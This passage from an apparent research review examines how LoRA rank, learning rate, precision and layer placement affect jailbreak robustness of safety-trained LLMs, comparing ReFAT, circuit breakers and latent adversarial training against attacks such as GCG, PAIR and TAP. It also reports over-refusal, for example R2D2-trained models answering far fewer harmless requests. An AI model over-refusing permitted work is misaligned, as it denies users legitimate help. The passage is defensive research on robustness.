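The scaling factor can therefore bias a comparison of ranks in either direction. If α stays fixed and the learning rate is too low, a useful increase in rank appears to do nothing. If α grows with r, as in the common rule α = 2r, and the learning rate stays fixed, the larger adapter also takes larger steps, which may account for any gain in robustness. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) shows that α and the learning rate can closely substitute for each other. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, high-rank LoRA scored 76.57% with α = 256 and a learning rate of 0.0001, and 76.12% with α = 16 and five times that learning rate.

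### Learning rates for adapters and full-parameter updates

Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, with a fit to sweeps on 14 Llama and Qwen models giving a ratio of 9.8. For runs of fewer than about 100 steps, they suggested a ratio nearer 15, based on what they called anecdotal evidence. Because LoRA's B matrix starts at zero, changes to A have little influence before a short run ends. RR and ReFAT both train for at most a few hundred steps.

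The ratio between the best learning rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning depends on how the adapter is initialised and scaled. When Chen and colleagues reversed the initialisation, with B random, A zero and a scaling factor of 1, the two best rates closely matched on most of their models. Neither group tested adversarial training, where the model learns from attacks that change as it learns. A factor of ten is a reasonable starting point for a search, but a researcher who gives adapters and full-parameter updates the same rate will almost certainly put one of them at a disadvantage.

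According to *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), the best learning rate for LoRA rises in proportion to the batch size, and tuning the learning rate matters much more than tuning the batch size. A comparison can therefore fix one fairly small batch size and search over learning rates. A small batch size also avoids most of LoRA's disadvantage at large batch sizes, and Thinking Machines found that both LoRA and full-parameter updates reached their best loss with small batches.

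Numerical precision is easier to overlook. Developers often store the frozen weights in 4-bit form when they train adapters, but a full-parameter update normally needs at least 16 bits. *MIXAT* (2025), a study of a method that adds embedding attacks to rephrased requests, includes results for Zephyr-7B after embedding-space adversarial training at both precisions. At least one attack succeeded on 67.5% of requests when the model was trained and tested in 4-bit form, and on 90.0% when it was trained and tested at the higher precision. The test used only 40 requests, but a gap that size could easily be mistaken for an advantage of adapters.

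### Equal utility

A model that refuses every request has an ASR of zero and is useless. Milder versions of this problem are common. *MIXAT* reports that R2D2 training on Zephyr-7B cut PAIR's success rate from 97.5% to 7.5% and left the MMLU score almost unchanged (56.2% before, 56.1% after). But the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model answered fell from 98.8% to 33.6%. The MMLU score also looked good partly because the questions were asked without the model's chat format. With that format, the R2D2 model scored 47.8% and the original model 55.6%. A fair measure of utility has to cover both ability and willingness to answer, in the same format that the attacks use.

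*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that ordinary refusal training on safety data alone made Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B much harder to jailbreak but reduced their MMLU scores to nearly zero, while the LoRA version kept its general performance. Too high a learning rate could cause the same collapse, so this result favours adapters only if the researchers tuned both versions equally well.

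The size of an update can move a model along the trade-off between robustness and utility even when its rank stays the same. *MIXAT* multiplied trained adapters by a constant between 0 and 1.5. As the constant rose, the attack success rate fell, but above 1 the models lost a lot of utility by refusing too much. If a rank-128 adapter ends training with a larger update than a rank-8 adapter, it may be harder to jailbreak for that reason alone.

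A trade-off curve lets a researcher compare the two forms of update at the same utility. The researcher trains each form several times with different weights on the harmless-data loss, then plots the attack success rate (ASR) of every resulting model against its utility. Suppose an adapter has an ASR of 8% and answers 90% of harmless requests, while a full-parameter update has an ASR of 5% and answers 80%. These results don't show which update is better, because the utilities differ. If the full-parameter curve has an ASR of 9% where the model answers 90% of harmless requests, the adapter is slightly better at that level. Sheshadri and colleagues similarly judged methods by their Pareto frontier, the set of models for which no alternative is better on one measure without being worse on the other.

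Saving the model at several steps of a single run is a way to draw the curve with less compute. This suits ReFAT better than RR, because ReFAT's loss stays the same throughout training while RR's loss weights shift. An early RR checkpoint has therefore trained on a different mixture of losses from a complete run, so varying the loss weights across runs gives a cleaner curve for RR.

### Strong attacks, optimised afresh

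An attack that almost never works will give two models nearly the same score even if one is much more fragile. On Zephyr-7B, AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm, succeeded on 2.5% of requests after embedding-space training and 0% after MixAT, the method introduced in *MIXAT*. PAIR succeeded on 42.5% and 0% respectively, so testing with AutoDAN alone would have hidden most of the difference.

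Reusing attack prompts weakens the test in the same way. The researchers took GCG strings optimised against three Zephyr models and tried them on adversarially trained versions of Llama-3-8B. They then ran GCG directly on each Llama model.

| Training of the Llama model | ASR with reused strings | ASR with fresh strings |
|---|---|---|
| MixAT | 0% | 22.5% |
| Embedding-space training | 0 to 2.5% | 10.0% |
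| Latent adversarial training | 0% | 0% |

With the reused strings, the three models look equally robust. Reuse can also bias a comparison, because strings optimised against the adapter model will usually work better on that model than on the full-parameter one. Each model needs its own attack, with the same number of optimisation steps and attempts. The number of attempts matters because an attacker who can sample ten replies needs only one of them to be harmful.

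The judge should also stay the same, though using the same judge doesn't prevent scoring errors. From reading replies by hand, Sheshadri and colleagues estimated that in some cases most of the attacks their automated judge counted as successes may have been failures. Such errors may not affect all models equally, because a judge may misjudge garbled text more often than plain refusals. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published conclusions about relative safety rest on unlike comparisons or poor measurements of this sort. A researcher can check for uneven errors by reading a sample of replies from every model without knowing which model wrote them.

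### Sampling error

An ASR is an estimate from a limited number of requests. If an attack succeeds with probability p and the researcher tests n independent requests, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 200 requests and an attack success rate (ASR) of 10%, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200), or 2.1 percentage points. The difference between two independent runs has a standard error √2 times as large, or 3.0 points, so a gap of less than about 6 points could be due to chance.

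To distinguish rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each model needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

requests. For 10% and 7% this gives about 1,350, more than five times the 240 requests in HarmBench's test set once copyright requests are excluded.

Testing both models on the same requests reduces the number of requests needed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models question by question, because a hard question tends to be hard for both and its difficulty then cancels out of the difference. The size of the reduction depends on how often the models disagree. If the attack succeeds against only the first model on 4% of requests and against only the second on 1%, the gap is still 3 percentage points, but about 430 requests are enough to detect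 it.

Repeated attempts on one request don't count as new requests. With five attempts on each of 200 requests, the formula for 1,000 independent trials gives a standard error of 0.9 points. If all five attempts on a request always have the same outcome, the true standard error is 2.1 points, the same as with one attempt per request. *evalci* (2026), which describes a statistical software library, notes that accounting for such repeats can more than triple the naive standard error. Repeats still help by averaging out the randomness in a model's replies. On ordinary benchmarks, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that this randomness was typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions.

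Attacks also add randomness. *MIXAT* reports three runs of PAIR against one model with embedding-space training, using the same 40 requests each time, and the attack succeeded 42.5%, 17.5% and 5.0% of the time. If chance acted independently on each request, the standard deviation would be at most about 6.5 points around the average of 21.7%. It was 19.1 points, so something must have affected many requests in a run at once. Results for the undefended model and the most robust one varied much less.

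### Variation between training seeds

Training the same method twice with different random seeds gives different models. Across three seeds of MixAT on Zephyr-7B, the attack success rate under the PAIR attack was 2.5%, 0% and 7.5%. The models answered 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8% of the harmless XSTest requests, a far wider spread. Using one seed per method could therefore misplace the whole trade-off curve.

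More requests don't reduce this variation. For k seeds per method, with a standard deviation of σ between seeds, the standard error of the difference is roughly

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{diff}}\approx\sqrt{2\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{k}+\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\right)}$$

Suppose σ, the standard deviation across seeds, is 3 points. With three seeds per method and 1,350 requests, the standard error is 2.7 points, which is too large to detect a 3-point difference reliably. Even with unlimited requests, detecting that difference reliably would take about 16 seeds per method.

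The assumed value is realistic. Sheshadri and colleagues reported a standard error of 2.1 points over three seeds for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with their full method when the attacker wrote the opening of the reply. This implies a standard deviation of about 3.6 points between runs, which includes randomness from the evaluation.

### A decisive experiment

A fair comparison could follow the learning-rate sweeps by Thinking Machines, but with an adversarial training objective instead of their ordinary one. The experiment would start from one chat model and compare adapters of rank 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 with a full-parameter update. All six runs would change the same matrices in the same layers and keep the token embedding table frozen, so that only the form of the update differed. A separate run that trained every weight would show how much training the remaining weights adds.

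All six would use the same data, objective, batch size, number of steps and numerical precision. ReFAT and RR would each need a separate experiment, because a rank that is enough for one objective may not be enough for the other. The adapters would use α/r scaling with a fixed α. The researcher would try perhaps five learning rates for each form and extend the search if the best one fell at the edge of the range. For adapters, the range would be centred on ten to fifteen times the full-parameter rate. Repeating this with four weights on the harmless-data loss would trace the trade-off curve and bring the total to 120 tuning runs.

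The researcher should choose the learning rate by robustness at a given utility, not by training loss, using requests that are not in the final test. Picking the best of many noisy results on the test requests would make both kinds of update look better than they are. The researcher would also fix the utility level for the main comparison in advance, then retrain the chosen settings with new seeds. The final attacks would include GCG, PAIR, prefilling the start of the reply and a direct attack on the activations, each optimised separately against each model.

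Evaluation would probably take more computing time than training. *MIXAT* estimates that GCG would take six days on one A100 graphics card to attack 240 requests on one model. At that speed, 1,350 requests would take 34 days per model, and 16 seeds of all six forms would take about 3,200 days. A more realistic aim is to detect a large difference, such as 15% against 5%. If σ is again 3 points, the same rough calculation gives five seeds and about 190 requests, for which GCG would need about 140 days on one card, or two weeks on ten.

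The pattern across ranks would help identify the cause of any gap. If the adapters' curves moved towards the full-parameter curve as the rank rose, the low-rank adapters would have lacked capacity. If adapters of every rank performed alike and the full-parameter update did better, the more likely cause would be how training proceeds through two matrices, and a higher rank would not help.

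## Does a higher rank make a model harder to jailbreak?

A higher rank made the model harder to jailbreak in the most direct published test. Gu, Wang and Mao (2025), in *Improve Safety Training of Large Language Models with Safety-Critical Singular Vectors Localization*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with ReFAT at five ranks. The average attack success rate fell from 17.3% at rank 8 to 9.7% at rank 128. However, the test covers only one training method, and its adapters start from specially chosen directions instead of the usual random ones.

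### Choosing the starting directions

Gu and colleagues mainly wanted to reduce the damage that safety training does to a model's ordinary abilities, rather than to study rank. They therefore started each adapter from directions in the weights that seemed to matter for refusals and little else.

They found these directions with a singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into a sum of rank-one terms:

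$$W=\sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Here v_i is an input direction, u_i is the output direction it produces, and σ_i is the strength of the connection. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 4,096 such terms.

To score the terms, the researchers ran two sets of text through the model. The safety set paired harmful instructions from AdvBench with the model's own refusals. The utility set was Alpaca-Cleaned, a collection of ordinary instructions and replies. For each weight matrix, they recorded the outputs on the reply tokens and found the 128 directions that best captured them. If U_s holds these directions for the safety set and U_t holds them for the utility set, the score of term i is

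$$\text{score}_i=\underbrace{\lVert U_s^{\top}u_i\rVert^2}_{\text{importance for safety}}-\underbrace{\lVert U_t^{\top}u_i\rVert^2}_{\text{importance for utility}}$$

Each importance ranges from 0, if u_i is at right angles to all 128 directions, to 1, if it lies entirely in the space they span. A term with a safety importance of 0.9 and a utility importance of 0.85 scores only 0.05, because ordinary replies use it almost as much as refusals do. A term with a safety importance of 0.5 and a utility importance of 0.1 scores 0.4 and ranks much higher.

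The score depends only on the output directions, not the input directions. It also can't separate recognising harm from other features of refusals, such as tone and stock phrases. A high score therefore doesn't prove that a direction helps the model recognise harmful requests.

The adapter starts from the k terms with the highest scores:

$$\Delta W=U_k\,\mathrm{diag}(\sigma)\,V_k^{\top}$$

The columns of U_k and V_k are the chosen output and input directions, and σ is a list of k strengths that all start at zero. Training therefore begins from the original model, as in ordinary LoRA, and the rank limit is the same. At the first step only σ receives a gradient. After that, U_k and V_k can change too, so the adapter starts with the chosen directions but isn't confined to them.

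### The rank sweep

Gu and colleagues wrote their own version of ReFAT because its code wasn't public. At rank 128, they set α to 256, which gives a scaling factor of 2, and used a learning rate of 0.00002. Yu and colleagues had used the same rank and learning rate with a scaling factor of 0.25.

The test used 200 harmful requests from HarmBench. It included GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and three other attacks. AmpleGCG is a language model that writes GCG-style strings, TAP explores a branching tree of rewritten prompts, and DrAttack splits a request into less suspicious pieces. The researchers sampled ten replies for each request and counted the attack as successful if any of the ten was harmful. This raises the measured ASR considerably. If each reply independently had a 1% chance of being harmful, the ASR would be 9.6%.

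The table gives the ASR in percent. The means are averages over the seven conditions.

| Condition | Before ReFAT | Rank 8 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 | Rank 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 7.5 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| GCG | 32.0 | 25.0 | 22.0 | 16.0 | 11.0 | 8.5 |
| AmpleGCG | 11.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| AutoDAN | 11.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| TAP | 39.0 | 31.5 | 27.0 | 24.0 | 19.5 | 19.5 |
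| PAIR | 21.0 | 17.5 | 18.0 | 15.5 | 17.0 | 15.5 |
| DrAttack | 25.5 | 25.0 | 25.5 | 22.5 | 19.5 | 16.0 |
| **Mean** | **21.1** | **17.3** | **16.0** | **13.7** | **11.3** | **9.7** |

The effect of rank depended on the attack. Against DrAttack, ReFAT barely helped at ranks 8 and 16 and clearly helped only at higher ranks. Against AutoDAN, rank 8 already halved the attack success rate, which left little for a higher rank to improve. PAIR's success rate barely changed with rank.

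The larger adapters gained robustness without sacrificing utility. The researchers measured conversation quality, instruction following, school maths and willingness to answer 100 harmless XSTest requests. The average of the four scores stayed between 81.4 and 82.3 at every rank, with no clear trend.

### Which differences exceed sampling error

The ten replies to each request produce only one recorded outcome, so the standard errors from the previous section apply here with n = 200. GCG's success rate fell from 25.0% to 8.5%, and this drop of 16.5 points, with a standard error of 3.6 points, is far larger than chance would explain.

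No single doubling of the rank gives a clear result for GCG. The biggest step, from 22.0% at rank 16 to 16.0% at rank 32, is only about one and a half times its standard error. A fourfold increase does give a clear difference wherever it starts:

| Increase in rank | Fall in GCG's ASR | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 32 | 9.0 points | 4.0 points |
| 16 to 64 | 11.0 points | 3.7 points |
| 32 to 128 | 7.5 points | 3.3 points |

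Between ranks 8 and 128, the drops for AmpleGCG, TAP and DrAttack also exceed twice their standard errors, but those for AutoDAN, PAIR and unattacked requests don't.

The 7.6-point fall in mean ASR from rank 8 to rank 128 is more than twice its standard error, which is about 1.2 points if the attacks succeed independently of one another and could be as high as 3.2 points if they tend to succeed on the same requests. But the largest fall between consecutive ranks, 2.4 points from rank 32 to rank 64, is only just twice its standard error even if the attacks are independent.

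Gu and colleagues published only the overall rates, which rules out the more sensitive comparison request by request.

They also reported only one result for each rank, so the figures don't show how much the ASR varies between training seeds. If the standard deviation between seeds is 3 points, as in the earlier example, the standard error of GCG's total fall rises from 3.6 to 5.6 points, but the fall is still almost three times as large. The order of the results also supports a real effect. If rank made no difference, the five GCG results would come out in this order only once in 120 times.

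### More directions or a larger update?

Gu and colleagues don't say whether they changed α along with the rank, so the improvement could come from larger updates rather than the extra directions.

Adam changes each strength in σ by roughly the learning rate at each step, so a strength can grow to only about 0.006 in one pass of about 317 steps. If U_k and V_k stay close to their starting values, the largest possible update with r directions is then proportional to the scaling factor times √r.

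If the researchers set α to twice the rank, as they did for ReFAT at rank 128 and for circuit breakers at rank 16, the scaling factor is 2 at every rank, and the update can grow four times as large at rank 128 as at rank 8. In that case, the rank-8 adapter might have become more robust with a higher learning rate. If they instead kept α at 256, the scaling factor at rank 8 would be 32, and the smallest adapter could make the largest update. A larger update would then be unlikely to explain the improvement at high rank.

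A larger update can lower the ASR even at the same rank. *MIXAT* showed this by rescaling adapters. As the update grew, the ASR fell faster for MixAT than for embedding-space adversarial training, and MixAT gave good robustness with little loss of utility at any size between half and full.

Larger updates could therefore still be the cause, even though utility stayed steady across the rank sweep, because MixAT's adapters could also grow over a wide range with little loss of utility. Separating the two explanations would require a search over learning rates at every rank, which Gu and colleagues don't report.

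### How much the special initialisation matters

With ReFAT, ordinary LoRA at rank 128 had a mean ASR of 12.3%, compared with 9.7% for the specially initialised adapter at the same rank. The specially initialised adapter had a mean ASR of 11.3% at rank 64, slightly better than ordinary LoRA at rank 128. So the initialisation may have mattered about as much as doubling the rank.

Gu and colleagues also initialized rank-128 adapters from singular vectors that they chose in other ways. Utility is again the average of the four scores.

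| Starting point | Mean ASR | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 12.3% | 80.5 |
| Random singular vectors | 10.6% | 80.9 |
| Vectors with the largest singular values | 10.5% | 81.4 |
| Vectors with the highest importance for safety | 10.6% | 81.3 |
| Vectors with the highest score | 9.7% | 82.2 |

Random singular vectors gave about two thirds of the improvement over ordinary LoRA. The remaining difference of 0.9 points is well within sampling error. Most of the benefit may therefore come from starting with singular vectors of any kind, or from how the separate strengths σ affect training, rather than from finding directions specific to safety.

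Another of their tests supports this. They added a second collection of harmful requests to the safety set and repeated the scoring, which replaced about 40% of the chosen vectors. The mean ASR after training was 9.9%, almost the same as with the original vectors.

This makes the rank sweep slightly more relevant to other adapters than its unusual starting point suggests. If the exact choice of vectors matters little, the effect of rank probably doesn't depend on that choice. But the researchers tested ordinary LoRA only at rank 128, so it's unclear whether LoRA's ASR would rise by the same amount at rank 8.

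The starting point made a bigger difference in embedding-space adversarial training. Ordinary LoRA ended with a mean ASR of 19.1% and a utility of 56.6, down from 82.2 before training, while the specially initialised adapter reached 10.2% and 76.8. The large drop in utility suggests that the settings for ordinary LoRA were poorly chosen. The three other choices of singular vectors gave mean ASRs between 15.6% and 15.8%. However, the published rates for random vectors and for those with the largest singular values are identical under all seven conditions. This may be a copying error, so the comparison deserves little weight.

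The special initialisation also helped ReFAT on Mistral-7B, where the mean ASR fell from 44.4% with ordinary LoRA to 38.6%. About half of that improvement came from better resistance to DrAttack. The researchers didn't vary the rank on this model.

### Giving each matrix a different rank

A fixed rank gives every matrix the same number of directions, whether or not they are all useful. Gu and colleagues also tried a variable rank. For each matrix, they kept just enough of the highest-scoring vectors to reach a chosen share of the sum of all positive scores. They then rounded the number of vectors up to a power of two, with a maximum of 128. At a share of 10%, MLP matrices got higher ranks than attention matrices.

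That version had 190 MB of trained parameters and a mean ASR of 10.1%, almost as low as the 9.7% of the 640 MB adapter with rank 128. Its low mean depends heavily on one attack, GCG, which succeeded on only 2.5% of requests, compared with 12.0% against larger variable-rank adapters and 8.5% against the 640 MB adapter.

The next table therefore includes the mean without GCG. The sizes for fixed ranks below 128 are calculated from the parameter formula, at two bytes per parameter.

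| Adapter | Size | Mean ASR | Mean ASR without GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable rank, 5% share | 70 MB | 16.2% | 15.2% |
| Fixed rank 16 | 80 MB | 16.0% | 15.0% |
| Fixed rank 32 | 160 MB | 13.7% | 13.3% |
| Variable rank, 10% share | 190 MB | 10.1% | 11.4% |
| Fixed rank 64 | 320 MB | 11.3% | 11.3% |
| Variable rank, 20% share | 386 MB | 11.2% | 11.1% |
| Variable rank, 30% share | 542 MB | 10.7% | 10.5% |
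| Fixed rank 128 | 640 MB | 9.7% | 9.9% |

Without GCG, the 190 MB adapter performs like the fixed rank-64 adapter. That saves about 40% of the parameters, rather than the 70% that the comparison with rank 128 implies. At 70 to 80 MB, variable rank has no advantage.

GCG's result also shows how noisy these experiments can be. The adapter with a 20% share starts with all the directions of the one with a 10% share and some more, so there is no obvious reason for GCG to succeed against it almost five times as often. The 9.5-point gap is more than three times its standard error, so the choice of requests is unlikely to explain it. Differences between training runs or attack runs are a more likely cause. If they can produce a gap this large, they could also explain some of the steps in the rank sweep, though probably not a fall that continues over five ranks and appears under several attacks.

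### A smaller adapter with a different objective

Gu and colleagues also trained ordinary rank-16 adapters with the circuit-breaker objective in layers 0 to 20 of the same model. These adapters take up 52 MB, about a twelfth as much as ReFAT's rank-128 adapters. Their mean ASR was 2.6%, compared with 12.3% for ReFAT with ordinary LoRA.

This result shows that a rank-16 update to Llama-3-8B-Instruct can bring the mean ASR on these requests and attacks down to 2.6%, according to the HarmBench judge. ReFAT's 16.0% at rank 16 is therefore not the lowest ASR an adapter of that rank can reach. The training objective seems to matter more than the size of the adapter. This may be because ReFAT has to train the model to give a particular refusal, while circuit breakers can turn the activations on harmful text towards any of many new directions.

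The comparison still isn't a matched test of the two objectives, because the learning rate was 0.0002 for circuit breakers and 0.00002 for ReFAT, and the methods adapted different layers. Circuit breakers can also produce meaningless text, which a judge of harmful content normally classifies as safe.

Refusing more requests doesn't explain the whole difference. The ordinary circuit-breaker model answered 84% of harmless XSTest requests, compared with 98% for ReFAT. With the researchers' special initialisation, the circuit-breaker model answered 96%, and its mean ASR stayed at 2.5%. Its average utility was 82.1, within a tenth of a point of their best ReFAT model's.

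But a count of refusals can miss garbled answers. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) measured how often defended models gave degenerate replies to harmless requests that look dangerous. Their circuit-breaker version of Llama-3-8B did so 77% of the time, and their Mistral-7B version 22.1%. These models came from different training runs than the circuit-breaker models of Gu and colleagues, which kept their scores in maths and conversation. A fair comparison with ReFAT would still need to check for degenerate replies.

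*MIXAT* tests the training objective more cleanly, because it compares methods that use the same kind of adapter. The researchers trained two versions of Zephyr-7B on a short schedule, one with embedding attacks on the original harmful requests and the other with half of those attacks applied to rephrased requests instead. At least one attack succeeded on 75% of requests against the first model and 15% against the second. The second model also answered more of the harmless XSTest requests (74.0%, up from 45.6%), so it wasn't simply refusing more. The test had only 40 harmful requests, but a 60-point difference is far larger than the sampling error. By comparison, no attack's success rate in the ReFAT sweep fell by more than 16.5 points between ranks 8 and 128.

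There is one hint that size matters for circuit breakers too. When Gu and colleagues used variable rank to cut the specially initialised adapter from 52 MB to 48 MB, its mean ASR rose from 2.5% to 4.8%. Most of the increase came from DrAttack, whose success rate rose from 6.0% to 17.5%. An 8% reduction in size seems too small to cause such a change, so the increase may again be variation between runs.

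### Latent adversarial training and circuit breakers

No one appears to have published a rank sweep for latent adversarial training or circuit breakers. Recent papers that train with these methods each use a single rank, usually the one used in earlier code.

Circuit-breaker adapters usually have rank 16. *HARC* (2026) sets both the rank and α to 16 for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with adapters in all the attention and MLP matrices. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses the same rank and α in layers 0 to 20, but trains for 500 steps instead of the 150 that Zou and colleagues used, because preliminary experiments showed that the models needed longer training to reroute harmful activations while keeping their behaviour on harmless text. A comparison of ranks at only 150 steps could therefore make low ranks look inadequate when the models actually needed more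 training.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) reports using rank-64 adapters (α = 64) for latent adversarial training of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The training was meant to stop the models from leaking information, so even a rank sweep in that setting wouldn't directly measure resistance to jailbreaks.

Wertheizer and colleagues used a different objective, training rank-32 adapters in every layer to make a model's activations on harmful prompts less similar to those of a second, frozen model. On Mistral-7B, the success rate of GCG prompts optimised against other models fell from 36% to 1.1%. TAP is a harder test because it targets the defended model directly, and it still succeeded 42% of the time on Llama-3-8B, compared with 50% before training. They tested only one rank, so the experiment can't show whether a higher-rank adapter would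 have resisted TAP better.

### A flat rank curve in vision-language models

Outside language-model safety, by contrast, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2024) concluded that a small rank is enough. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models through Low-Rank Adaptation*, they trained BLIP, a model that matches images with captions, on images with tiny adversarial changes of at most 1/255 of the brightness range per pixel. They then measured how often it still retrieved the right match. On Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs, performance stayed stable as the rank rose.

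The AdvLoRA method also initializes its adapters in an unusual way. It groups the columns of each weight matrix into clusters, one for each unit of rank, and builds the adapter's two matrices from these clusters. It then adjusts the two matrices so that their product approximates the original weights.

Flickr30K was a poor dataset for testing the effect of rank, because adversarial training changed scores so little there. AdvLoRA's average retrieval score under attack was 75.5 after ordinary training and 78.8 after adversarial training. With a gain of just over 3 points, scores could look flat across ranks even if rank mattered. On MSCOCO, a larger collection of captioned images, adversarial training raised the score from 60.3 to 76.1, so a rank sweep there would have been more informative.

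The MSCOCO results suggest that an adapter's starting point can matter a lot at a fixed size. Ordinary LoRA had the same 2.8 million trained parameters as AdvLoRA but scored 57.7 after adversarial training, slightly below its 58.4 after ordinary training. Ji and colleagues list a single learning rate of 0.00001 for the image experiments, which is low for LoRA, so poor tuning may explain some of that gap.

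The retrieval task also differs from jailbreak defence. Its attack makes small changes to an image's pixels, and the model has to keep matching the image to the same caption. In jailbreak defence, a chat model has to change its answer to a harmful request while an attacker rewrites the whole prompt. The rank that is enough for retrieval may therefore be too low for ReFAT.

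## Does it matter which modules and layers are adapted?

Placement matters in one strict sense, because an adapter that gets no gradient from the training loss never changes. There is little direct evidence about which of the layers that do get a gradient need adapters. Researchers have more often compared the layers that the attack perturbs during training, which is a separate choice. The evidence on target modules is also indirect, because the main experiments adapt the attention and MLP matrices together.

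### Layers that the loss can't reach

Training changes a weight only if the loss depends on it. Each layer's output depends on that layer and the ones below it, so a loss on one layer's activations gives no gradient to the layers above.

Consider a network of four layers, each of which multiplies its input by a single weight. If every weight is 2 and the input x is 1, the layers output h₁ = 2, h₂ = 4, h₃ = 8 and h₄ = 16. Let the loss be ½h₂², which pushes layer 2's output towards zero, loosely as RR pushes a cosine towards zero. The gradients are

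$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial w_1}=h_2w_2x=8,\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial w_2}=h_2h_1=8,\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial w_3}=\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial w_4}=0$$

Layers 3 and 4 keep their original weights however long the training lasts.

The same thing happens in RR, where the last loss layer is layer 20. Adapters in layers 0 to 10 receive gradients from the losses at layers 10 and 20, while adapters in layers 11 to 20 receive them only from the loss at layer 20. An adapter in layers 21 to 31 would receive none, and because B starts at zero, its product BA would stay at zero. Putting adapters in all 32 layers would therefore use 52% more adapter parameters than adapting layers 0 to 20 but produce the same model.

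The exact boundary depends on how the software numbers the activations. If it counts the token embeddings as activation 0, then activation 20 is the output of layer 19, and even the adapter in layer 20 does nothing.

RR leaves layers 21 to 31 unchanged because of its loss, not because it uses LoRA. Without weight decay, a full-parameter update with the same loss would leave them unchanged too. It would train about 4.6 billion of the 6.98 billion weights in the layer matrices, plus the token embeddings. The eleven unchanged layers are therefore no reason to expect a full-parameter update to do better.

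Freezing the upper layers helps preserve the original model's output on harmless text, because if the activations at layer 20 match the original's at every token, the final output matches too. On harmful text, however, the loss doesn't determine what the upper layers do with the rerouted activations, which may be why the model sometimes writes meaningless text instead of a refusal.

An attacker might also be able to exploit the upper layers, which RR leaves untrained. Zou and colleagues tested RR against an activation attack that changed the outputs of layers 12 to 21 in a 32-layer model. All but one of those ten layers had adapters, so the test doesn't cover an attack confined to the untrained layers above. RR might still resist such an attack, because any harmful text the model wrote would pass through the adapted layers again before the next token.

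### Layers that can respond to the attack

LAT and ReFAT compute the loss on the model's output, so every layer receives a gradient. However, a layer below the perturbation processes the same input whether or not the attack is present.

In the four-layer network, suppose an attack adds −2 to the output of layer 2. Layer 3 then receives 2 instead of 4, and the final output falls from 16 to 8. If the loss is half the squared distance from the original output of 16, the gradients are

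$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial w_1}=\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial w_2}=-64,\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial w_3}=\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial w_4}=-32$$

All four layers can learn, but layers 1 and 2 can only compensate for the attack in advance. If training raises layer 2's output from 4 to 6, the network again produces 16 under attack, but it produces 24 without one. If layer 2's output stays at 4, layer 3 receives 2 with the attack and 4 without it. With a nonlinear function, layer 3 could turn both inputs into 8, which would keep the final output at 16 in either case.

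A real model's lower layers have activations with thousands of dimensions, so they could spread information about a request's harmfulness over several directions to help some of it survive the attack. They still can't detect the attack and correct for it.

The methods differ in how many layers can make such a correction:

- In embedding-space adversarial training, the perturbation enters below the first layer, so every adapter can respond to it.
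- Targeted LAT perturbs layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. If it acts on each layer's output, layers 9 to 16 can respond only to the perturbation at layer 8, and layer 31 is the only one that can respond to all four. Layers 0 to 8 can respond only if training also includes an attack on the embeddings.
- In ReFAT, roughly the first quarter of the layers come before any removal of the refusal feature. With rank-128 adapters throughout Llama-3-8B, about 84 million trained parameters sit in layers that can't respond to the attack.

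The early adapters in ReFAT may still be useful, because they could help later layers recognise harmful requests without the refusal feature. Moving the feature to another single direction would not help for long, because Yu and colleagues re-estimated the direction every four steps and removed the new one as well.

### How researchers chose the adapted layers

For RR on text, the loss explains why the adapters stop at layer 20 but not why they start at layer 0. Zou and colleagues selected their hyperparameters on HarmBench's validation set, but they don't say whether they tried other adapter placements. The ablations they describe change the training data and the form of the loss.

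One of their measurements suggests that the earliest adapters have little effect. In the prefilling example, the activations at layer 5 barely changed, although the adapters in layers 0 to 5 received gradients and could have altered them. Most of the visible rerouting therefore happened between layers 6 and 10. The first six adapters may still be necessary, since later layers can amplify a small early change.

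Adapting three layers was enough for a large effect in a model that accepts images. For LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, Zou and colleagues applied the loss at layer 16, put adapters only in layers 14 to 16, and froze the image encoder. The loss could also have trained adapters in all the earlier layers, so this was a much tighter restriction than in the text version. At the same rank, adapters in these three layers have one seventh as many parameters as adapters in layers 0 to 20.

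Without an attack, the share of 133 harmful requests with images that this model answered fell from 77.4% to 2.3%. Under an attack that used gradients to alter each image, with 1,000 search steps and a limit of 32/255 of the brightness range per pixel, the share fell from 91.0% to 14.3%. The score on MMMU, a test of understanding text and images, barely changed, from 34.7 to 34.2.

These results show that RR doesn't always need adapters in most of the network, but they don't show that three layers work as well as seventeen. Zou and colleagues report no results for other placements in this model. The text experiments used a different loss layer, training set and attack, so the difference between the two sets of results can't be attributed to placement.

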